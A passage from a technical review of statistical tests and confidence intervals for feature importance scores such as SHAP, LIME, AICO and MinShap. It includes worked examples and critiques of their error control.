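The correct ranking was unknown, so they used the most common ranking across the 50 runs instead. This is reasonable unless two scores are almost tied. Runs that verified nothing counted as error-free. On the German credit data at the 0.05 level, the test failed to verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs. The median number of verified ranks was one at that level and two at the 0.2 level.

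StableSHAP's highest measured error rates equalled its targets of 10% and 20%. This is better evidence of error control than it appears, because each maximum is taken over 30 rates, each measured from only 50 runs. If the true rate were 10% for every input, at least one measured rate would almost certainly be above 10%. SPRT-SHAP's error rate never exceeded 8%, but at the 0.1 level the method did not verify the order of the top five features on any dataset.

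For LIME, the paper adapts S-LIME by testing each of the K steps at level α/K. The highest error rate was 6%, against a target of 10%. On two of the datasets, the procedure could not verify an order for the top five features.

### Confidence intervals for ranks

In *Confident Feature Ranking*, Neuhof and Benjamini assume exact SHAP scores and a fixed model, and treat the choice of cases to explain as random. Their method gives each feature an interval of possible ranks, and the intervals simultaneously contain all the true ranks with a chosen probability.

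They compare every pair of features with a paired t-test on the absolute SHAP values and apply the Holm correction to all the p-values. A feature's best possible rank is one more than the number of features that score significantly higher. Its worst possible rank is the total number of features minus the number that score significantly lower.

Their example is a model that predicts bicycle rentals. With 50 cases and a confidence level of 90%, the results were as follows, with rank 1 the most important:

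| Feature | Mean absolute SHAP value | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Hour | 129.0 | 1 |
| Year | 44.8 | 2 |
| Temperature | 33.8 | 3–4 |
| Working day | 29.0 | 3–5 |
| Month | 24.0 | 4–5 |
| Weather | 10.9 | 6 |
| Day | 5.7 | 7 |

To choose the top three, Neuhof and Benjamini keep every feature that could be among them: hour, year, temperature and working day. This list contains all of the true top three with a probability of at least 90%, but it may also include features that do not belong. An analyst who wants to avoid wrong inclusions can instead keep only the features whose worst possible rank is 3 or better, which are hour and year.

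In most of their simulations, all the intervals were correct at once almost 100% of the time, more than the required 90%. The method failed when a few cases had extremely large SHAP values. With 3,000 cases, all the intervals were correct in only 1% of those simulations, or 14% with a correction based on resampling. They recommend a robust test for such data, but robust tests often compare medians or trimmed means, which may rank the features differently from the usual mean.

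They also applied the method to repeated training, with permutation importance as the score. They trained each of 10 or 40 models on a different sample of criminal records, so the intervals described variation between models.

### The size of SHAP values in the population

Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, replace the fitted model with the true regression function, μ(x) = E[Y | X = x], the expected outcome for a person with features x. Let φ(x) be a feature's marginal SHAP score for this function. They construct confidence intervals for two population averages:

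- mean absolute SHAP: E|φ(X)|
- mean squared SHAP: E[φ(X)²]

The simplest way to estimate the size of a feature's SHAP values is to fit a model and average their absolute values or squares. But an error in the model carries over directly to the average. With 10,000 people, the random error from sampling them might be about 0.01 and the model's error 0.05, so an interval based only on the sampling error would be much too narrow.

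For the mean square, Whitehouse and colleagues therefore add two corrections and average the following expression over pairs of people:

φ̂(X)² + 2φ̂(X) × [ψ(X, X′) − φ̂(X)] + a(X′) × [Y′ − μ̂(X′)].

Here φ̂ and μ̂ are estimates of φ and μ from separate data, and ψ(X, X′) is the SHAP calculation for one person, with the unknown features taken from the other. The second term corrects errors in φ̂. The third term uses the other person's actual outcome Y′ to correct errors in μ̂, weighted by a(X′), which measures how much the prediction at X′ affects the result. The remaining error involves products of two errors, such as 0.05² = 0.0025, which is small compared with 0.01. The 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 σ̂/√n, where σ̂ is an estimated standard deviation.

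These corrections do not work directly for the absolute value because it has a kink at zero. Whitehouse and colleagues replace |φ| with the smooth function |φ| × tanh(β|φ|). With β = 100, a score of 0.1 is practically unchanged, while a score of 0.01 becomes 0.0076. They increase β with the sample size, fast enough for the distortion to vanish but slowly enough for the corrections to keep working.

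The intervals are approximate and rely on large samples. They also require a bounded outcome and fitted functions that approach the true ones fast enough. Every combination of feature values that marginal SHAP creates must also be possible in the population. The experiments measure errors in the estimated function φ, but not how often the intervals contain the true averages.

### Why a true value of zero is difficult

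Checking whether the interval excludes zero may not be a valid test of whether a feature matters. If the feature has no effect on μ, its SHAP score is zero for everyone, and the standard deviation in the formula is also zero. The estimate and its standard error then both shrink faster than usual as the sample grows, and their ratio need not follow a normal distribution.

Estimating the square of a mean causes the same problem. Suppose n measurements have a standard deviation of 1 and an average of m. The usual standard error of m² is 2|m|/√n, and dividing m² by it gives the test statistic √n|m|/2. If the true mean is zero, √n × m has a standard normal distribution, so the statistic exceeds 1.645 only about 0.1% of the time, instead of 5%. This test is too cautious, but for SHAP, leftover errors in the fitted functions could also make a test too lenient.

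Whitehouse and colleagues suggest setting a minimum for the estimated standard deviation. In large samples, the interval for an irrelevant feature then almost always contains zero, but the test has less power. With a minimum of 0.5 and 10,000 people, the interval extends at least 0.0098 on each side of the estimate, so it contains zero whenever the estimate is smaller than that. Whitehouse and colleagues leave fully general tests of relevance to future work.

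### A correct ranking with a null feature at the top

When the outcome is unrelated to all ten features in a dataset, a fitted model still gives them slightly different weights by chance. With enough sampling, Goldwasser and Hooker's procedure can verify the order of the features' scores. That order is correct for the model, but every feature satisfies both the marginal and the conditional null. Population SHAP avoids this particular problem because all ten population scores are zero.

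However, a suppressor variable can come first even in the population. Imagine three blood measurements that each reflect the severity of a disease, Y, but also a disturbance h in the laboratory equipment:

xᵢ = Y + h + eᵢ, for i = 1, 2, 3.

A fourth feature, x₄ = h, is the reading from a blank sample, which contains no blood and records only the disturbance. All the terms are independent and normally distributed with mean 0. The standard deviation is 2 for h and 1 for Y and each eᵢ. The best possible prediction of severity is

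μ(x) = 0.25(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − 0.75x₄.

The mean absolute SHAP value is about 1.20 for the blank sample and 0.49 for each blood measurement. With 100 patients, the blank sample's lead of 0.71 is more than seven standard errors. Neuhof and Benjamini's method requires a lead of about 2.7 standard errors at a confidence level of 95%, so it will almost always put the blank sample first and give the blood measurements ranks 2 to 4.

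These ranks are correct, and more data would only confirm them. But the blank sample is independent of the disease, so selecting it is a Type-I error under the marginal null. If researchers repeated the study many times, the top feature would be a false selection almost every time, even though the rank intervals would be correct at least 95% of the time.

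## Scores redesigned so that they can be tested

The methods in the last few sections keep SHAP or LIME scores and try to work out what can be concluded from them. Other researchers have replaced these scores with ones whose behaviour under a null hypothesis they can derive or simulate. The new scores lack some of what makes SHAP popular, such as the ability to explain single predictions.

### Averaging squared gradients

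Horel and Giesecke (2019), in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, start from the gradient. They assume that the outcome is f₀(X) plus noise, where f₀ is the unknown true function, and define the importance of feature j as

λⱼ = E[(∂f₀/∂xⱼ)²],

the average squared gradient over the population. The null hypothesis is λⱼ = 0, which means that changing xⱼ never changes f₀. If the noise is independent of the features, this amounts to the conditional null. Squaring prevents cancellation. For f₀ = x₁x₂, the gradient for x₁ is x₂, which may average zero, but its square does not.

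The analyst trains a network and averages its squared gradients over the data. An irrelevant feature still gets a positive score, because the network never fits f₀ perfectly. Horel and Giesecke prove that in large samples this chance score, multiplied by

r² = (n / log n)^((d + 1)/(2d + 1)),

follows a mixture of chi-square distributions, where n is the number of observations and d the number of features. With 100,000 observations and eight features, r² is only about 122. In linear regression, the corresponding factor for a squared coefficient would be 100,000. A neural network can take many more shapes than a straight line, so the theory allows chance gradients to fade much more slowly.

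The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of S-shaped units and a squared-error loss, and it assumes that training comes close to the best possible fit. The features must be continuous, and every combination of values within their ranges must be possible. These conditions rule out yes/no features, such as mutations, and exact copies of a feature.

Horel and Giesecke simulated an outcome that depended on seven of eight features. In one dataset, the irrelevant feature scored 0.0000042, far below the weakest relevant feature's 0.0101. The theoretical cut-off for selecting a feature is hard to compute, so they tried two approximations at the 5% significance level, each on 250 datasets. The test wrongly selected the irrelevant feature 35% of the time with the first approximation and never with the second. It always found the relevant features with both.

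They call the second result perfect, but an accurate 5% test would have made about 12 errors in 250 datasets. The two approximations to the same distribution miss the nominal rate in opposite directions, so the theorem alone does not determine the cut-off. A further simulation with correlated features had an error rate of 0.4%, but the irrelevant feature was still independent of all the others. The simulation therefore did not test the harder case of an irrelevant feature that is correlated with a relevant one.

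When applied to 76,247 house sales in California, the test found 64 of 68 features significant at the 5% level. With so much data, significance hardly narrows the list, so the size of the score has to be used to narrow it further. Mandel and Barnett's *Permutation-Based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks* also uses gradients but obtains the null distribution by permutation, so the test can be used with a variety of networks.

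The squared gradient no longer shows whether a feature raises or lowers the outcome, and the test says nothing about an individual patient.

### Scoring a feature by held-out loss

The holdout randomization test of Tansey and colleagues is a conditional randomization test that uses a model's average loss on held-out data as its statistic. The analyst redraws feature j only in the held-out data, so each redraw requires new predictions but no refitting. The p-value is valid for any model, even one that an adversary chose, as long as the choice did not involve the held-out data.

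The earlier example of a penalised linear model shows the benefit. The model gave x₁ a weight of 0.725 and the redundant x₂ a weight of 0.225 because of their correlation of 0.9. The table shows the model's average squared error, not counting the noise in the outcome:

| Held-out data | Error |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.015 |
| x₂ shuffled | 0.126 |
| x₂ redrawn given x₁ | 0.015 |
| x₁ shuffled | 1.171 |
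| x₁ redrawn given x₂ | 0.290 |

Shuffling x₂ increases the model's error, so permutation importance would report x₂ as important. Redrawing x₂ given x₁ leaves the expected error unchanged, so the test correctly treats x₂ as null. The last two rows show that redrawing also reduces power. The redrawn x₁ resembles the real one, so the error rises only about a quarter as much as it does with shuffling, and it would rise even less if the correlation were higher. This loss of power comes with testing the conditional null, because the test measures only the information a feature adds to the others.

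Tansey and colleagues guard against errors in the estimated feature distribution by weighting the redraws pessimistically. Suppose that several fits of the distribution put the correct weight of every redraw between 0.8 and 1.3. A redraw that does at least as well as the real data then counts as 1.3, and one that does worse counts as 0.8. If two of 19 redraws do at least as well, the p-value rises from 3/20 = 0.15 to 3.6/17.2 = 0.21.

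Unlike knockoffs, the test does not change the model's inputs. A hospital can apply it to an existing model if it has patients with known outcomes whose data were not used to train the model. But the result describes how a feature relates to the outcome across those patients, not how the model reached any one prediction.

### AICO

AICO, short for Add-In Covariates, avoids estimating the feature distribution. Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn (2025), in *AICO*, mask a feature by replacing it with a fixed value, usually its mean in the training data. For each test case they compute the feature effect

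Δ = score with the real value − score with the masked value,

where the score might be minus the squared error. If a patient's outcome is 10 and the model predicts 9 with her real blood pressure and 7 with the average one, then Δ = −1 − (−9) = 8.

The null hypothesis is that the median of Δ is zero or less, so that the real value helps in at most half of all cases. AICO tests this with a sign test, which only counts how many effects are positive. If the median is exactly zero, each effect is positive with probability ½, and the count is distributed like the number of heads in fair coin tosses. This holds for any model and any number of test cases, as long as the cases are independent and the effects have a continuous distribution.

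With 100 test cases, 59 or more positive effects occur by chance 4.43% of the time, and 58 or more occur 6.66% of the time. To reach a false rejection rate of exactly 5%, the test always rejects the null at 59 or more and rejects it at random 26% of the time at 58. An analyst who wants to avoid this random step can instead report the range of p-values from 0.0443 to 0.0666.

*Computationally Efficient Feature Significance and Importance for Machine Learning Models* (Horel and Giesecke, 2019) describes an earlier version of the method that masked all the other features as well. Horel and Giesecke found that this version selected many uninformative features, because a flexible network makes some use of them. They added a margin, requiring each feature to reduce the loss by at least a chosen percentage. They raised this percentage until the test selected almost no features in networks with random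 weights. AICO as tested has no such margin.

#### Which null is it?

Giesecke and colleagues prove that a feature satisfying the conditional null has an effect of zero when the model is the true regression function, but the test uses a fitted model. In the penalised linear model above, with a noise standard deviation of 1, using the real x₂ instead of its mean improves the prediction in about 54% of cases. With 10,000 test cases, AICO selects x₂ if at least about 5,080 effects are positive, and typically about 5,420 are. Selecting x₂ is correct under AICO's own null, because the real value does help this model, but it is a false selection under the conditional null.

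A test of the median effect can miss rare features. If 1% of patients have a mutation and the masked value is "absent", the effect is zero for the other 99%, so the median is zero and the test can never select the mutation. Giesecke and colleagues therefore suggest replacing the value of a yes/no feature with its opposite.

The other features can be masked too, or left at their real values. Masking them makes the score independent of how the features are correlated, but it hides pure interactions. If a model multiplies two features, each with a mean of zero, revealing one while the other stays at its mean doesn't change the model's output. Leaving the others at their real values, as Giesecke and colleagues did in their experiments, finds these interactions, but their proof that correlations don't matter doesn't cover this version.

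#### Comparison with other tests

Giesecke and colleagues simulated 19 features, 12 of them relevant, and trained neural networks on a million cases. They ran each test on 500,000 further cases and repeated everything ten times. Besides the holdout randomization test and knockoffs, they included LOCO and the conditional permutation test. LOCO, short for "leave one covariate out", retrains the model without a feature and tests whether predictions get worse. The conditional permutation test is a variant of the conditional randomization test that rearranges a feature's existing values instead of drawing new ones.

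The table adds up the ten repetitions at the 5% level, so a perfect method would make 120 correct selections and no false ones out of a possible 70:

| Method | Numeric outcome: correct | Numeric outcome: false | Yes/no outcome: correct | Yes/no outcome: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AICO | 120 | 0 | 120 | 4 |
| Conditional permutation test | 120 | 11 | 120 | 9 |
| Holdout randomization test | 120 | 4 | 108 | 13 |
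| LOCO | 120 | 2 | 120 | 33 |
| Knockoffs, neural-network feature model | 115 | 8 | 118 | 4 |
| Knockoffs, normal feature model | 120 | 21 | 114 | 11 |

Seventy tests of true nulls at the 5% level should produce 3.5 false selections on average. AICO made four, which is a good result, although the paper's claim that it avoids false discoveries for yes/no outcomes is slightly too strong. The same four remain at the 1% level, where fewer than one would be expected. One possible reason is that only about 10% of the outcomes were "yes". If a network by chance gives slightly lower probabilities whenever an irrelevant feature is away from its mean, using the feature's real value instead of the mean improves the score for most of the "no" cases, so the median effect is positive.

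LOCO's 33 errors probably come from retraining. A retrained network is slightly better or worse than the original by chance, and with 500,000 test cases even a tiny difference is statistically significant. The knockoff results are harder to compare because knockoffs bound the FDR rather than the error rate of each test. The knockoff rule with the added 1 in its threshold needs at least 20 selections for a target of 5%. There were only 19 features, so the comparison seems to have used the weaker rule, without the added 1.

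None of the seven irrelevant features was correlated with a relevant one, so the simulation did not test the case where AICO's null and the conditional null differ most.

AICO's clearest advantage is speed. It needs only two sets of predictions per feature. For the numeric outcome, it was more than a thousand times faster than LOCO, the next fastest of the tests, and almost a hundred times faster than knockoffs with a normal feature model. However, it needs many test cases when effects are small. For the yes/no outcome, one relevant feature was selected in all ten repetitions with 100,000 test cases, in five with 10,000 and in none with 1,000.

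#### Unstable SHAP rankings

Giesecke and colleagues also ranked the features in each of the ten repetitions. The ranking by median effect stayed stable, but the SHAP rankings changed a great deal from one repetition to the next, and two versions of SHAP, one of them Kernel SHAP, produced different rankings. Giesecke and colleagues attribute this to noise in the data and question whether SHAP is useful for measuring importance.

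The instability is real, but its main cause may be SHAP's own random sampling rather than noise in the training data. Each of the ten networks was trained on a million cases and explained more than 99% of the variance, so they should have been nearly identical. Hwang, Lee and colleagues found that SHAP's sampling was the larger source of disagreement when data were plentiful.

AICO gives an effect for every case, which could serve as an explanation of a single prediction. But the guarantee applies only to the median effect, and the effects of different features do not add up to the prediction as SHAP scores do.

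### MinShap

Zheng and Raskutti stay closer to the Shapley value. They start with a Shapley score that averages how much adding feature j to a model reduces the prediction error, over all orders of adding the features. Their score, MinShap, takes the smallest of these reductions instead of the average.

Their example is a chain in which each variable is the previous one plus independent noise: X₁ leads to X₂, X₂ to X₃, and X₃ to the outcome Y. All the variances added along the way are 1. The best possible squared error is 4 with no features, 3 with X₁, 2 with X₂ and 1 with X₃. Once X₃ is known, the other two add nothing, so X₁ and X₂ satisfy the conditional null. The contributions are:

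| Order | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂, X₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₁, X₃, X₂ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| X₂, X₁, X₃ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X₂, X₃, X₁ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X₃, X₁, X₂ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| X₃, X₂, X₁ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.83 |
| **Minimum (MinShap)** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both null features, X₁ and X₂, have positive averages because they reduce the error when X₃ is missing, and more data would not change this. Their minimums are zero because each comes after X₃ in at least one order. Across all features, the averages add up to 3, the total reduction in error, but the minimums add up to only 1, so MinShap no longer divides the model's performance among the features.

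#### When a minimum of zero means irrelevant

The conditional null concerns only what a feature adds when all the others are known, but the minimum covers every other combination too. For the two to agree, a feature that adds nothing to one set of features must also add nothing to the full set. Zheng and Raskutti prove this from two assumptions about the causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects:

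- **Faithfulness:** every independence in the data follows from the graph, and none comes from effects that happen to cancel.
- **No reverse causation:** the outcome does not cause any of the features.

Faithfulness fails when two coin flips together determine an outcome but neither flip alone helps predict it. Each flip's minimum contribution is then zero, so MinShap misses both.

The second assumption is a serious restriction in medicine, where many measurements are effects of the disease. In the earlier example of age and blood pressure, MinShap leaves age out because it is useless on its own, even though the conditional null is false. A hidden common cause of blood pressure and the disease could lead to the same mistake. A reader who wants features associated with the disease would want age left out anyway. A feature's minimum contribution is positive only if the feature helps both alone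 and alongside all the others, so a pure suppressor variable never passes if the contributions are known exactly.

#### The bound on Type-I errors

MinShap estimates the contributions for K random orders and selects a feature if the smallest exceeds

t = √(−2 ln α) × its standard error.

For α = 0.05, that is 2.45 standard errors. By the theorem, a null feature passes with probability below α if the two assumptions hold and K is large enough.

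The number of random orders needed, K, depends on how many features must come before feature j to make it redundant. If s features must, a random order places j after all of them with probability 1/(s + 1). With s = 8 and K = 50, the probability that none of the orders does this is (8/9)⁵⁰, or 0.3%. With K = 16, which Zheng and Raskutti use in some of their experiments, it is 15%. The proof leaves out this possibility, so in the worst case the bound is α plus that probability, which is about 20% for α = 5% and K = 16.

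The standard error is also a problem when a feature adds nothing. The true difference in error then has no variance, as with population SHAP values of zero, so the estimate need not follow the normal distribution that the theory relies on.

#### Taking the largest p-value

A related version, Max-p, converts each contribution into a p-value and selects the feature only if the largest p-value is below α. The null hypothesis is that at least one contribution is truly zero. If so, the p-value for that contribution falls below α with probability at most α, and the largest p-value cannot be smaller, so Max-p needs no correction for the number of orders. By contrast, SHAP-XRT's global null is false if the feature matters for even one coalition, and its test does need a correction.

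Requiring every contribution to pass reduces power. If a relevant feature had a 95% chance of passing in each order and the orders were independent, it would pass in all 50 only 8% of the time. The real loss is smaller because all the contributions come from the same data, but adding orders still makes it harder to select any feature.

To recover some power, Zheng and Raskutti also offer tests that require only a set share of the contributions, such as 70%, to be non-zero, which changes the null hypothesis. A feature that becomes redundant only after eight others are known can pass such a test even though it satisfies the conditional null, because its contributions are non-zero in up to 89% of orders. Two of the three versions also assume independent p-values, but the p-values are all computed from the same observations, even though the orders are drawn independently.

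#### Simulations and real data

Zheng and Raskutti compared MinShap and Max-p with LOCO, the lasso and GCM, on four kinds of outcome with 20 features and 3,000 observations. GCM predicts the outcome and a feature from all the other features, then tests whether the prediction errors are correlated. MinShap and Max-p were the most accurate on average and controlled Type-I errors. LOCO selected too many irrelevant features, GCM missed relevant ones, and the lasso worked well only for the mostly linear outcome.

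They also measured how similar each method's lists of selected features were across 100 simulated datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarity ranged from 0.78 to 0.98 for MinShap and from 0.67 to 0.74 for LOCO. Running LOCO on many random halves of the data and keeping the features it selected most often closed most of this gap but took much longer.

In three of the four settings, Zheng and Raskutti describe correlations only among relevant features. Those settings have no null feature that carries information about a relevant one, like X₁ and X₂ in the chain, so they hardly test the problem that MinShap is meant to solve.

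With small samples, LOCO and GCM did better than MinShap, and MinShap also lost accuracy as the share of relevant features grew. In real data on California house prices, MinShap with a random forest selected only income, latitude and longitude. A model using these three features had a squared error of 0.346, compared with 0.316 for a model using the seven that GCM selected, so at least some of the features MinShap omitted probably carry useful information.

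Correlation makes this worse. Horel and Giesecke consider Y = 2 + X₁ + X₂ plus noise with a variance of 10, where both features have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.85. X₁ reduces the squared error by 3.42 if it is added to the model first but by only 0.28 if it is added second. The Shapley value is the average, 1.85, while MinShap has to detect the smaller reduction. With 1,000 cases, 0.28 is about 2.6 standard errors, so even with perfectly fitted models X₁ would pass the threshold of 2.45 only slightly more than half the time. In Horel and Giesecke's simulations of this example, LOCO missed each feature about half the time, while their own test, which reveals one feature and masks the rest, always found both. But their test would also select a feature that merely copies a relevant one, if the model had given the copy some weight.

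### Tests in the xplainfi package

*xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) describes an R package that offers several tests of this kind. They include LOCO with a test based on individual cases, and the conditional predictive impact, which tests whether a model's loss rises when a knockoff replaces a feature. A variant handles a mix of numbers and categories. The package separates three possible targets: one fitted model, the learning procedure that produced it, and the true relation between features and outcome. It does not correct the user's choice of question.

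For the learning procedure, the package refits the model on repeated random splits of the data. Because the splits overlap, their results are not independent, so the package applies a t-test with a larger variance. It warns users who run fewer than ten splits. Burk and colleagues point out that nobody has specifically studied this test for LOCO. They recommend controlling the FDR in exploratory work and the FWER when the aim is to confirm a finding.

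The package also computes SAGE, which divides a model's performance among the features using Shapley values. SAGE's original algorithm produces intervals around its scores, but Burk and colleagues do not offer these intervals as statistical inference because it is unclear how often they contain the true value.
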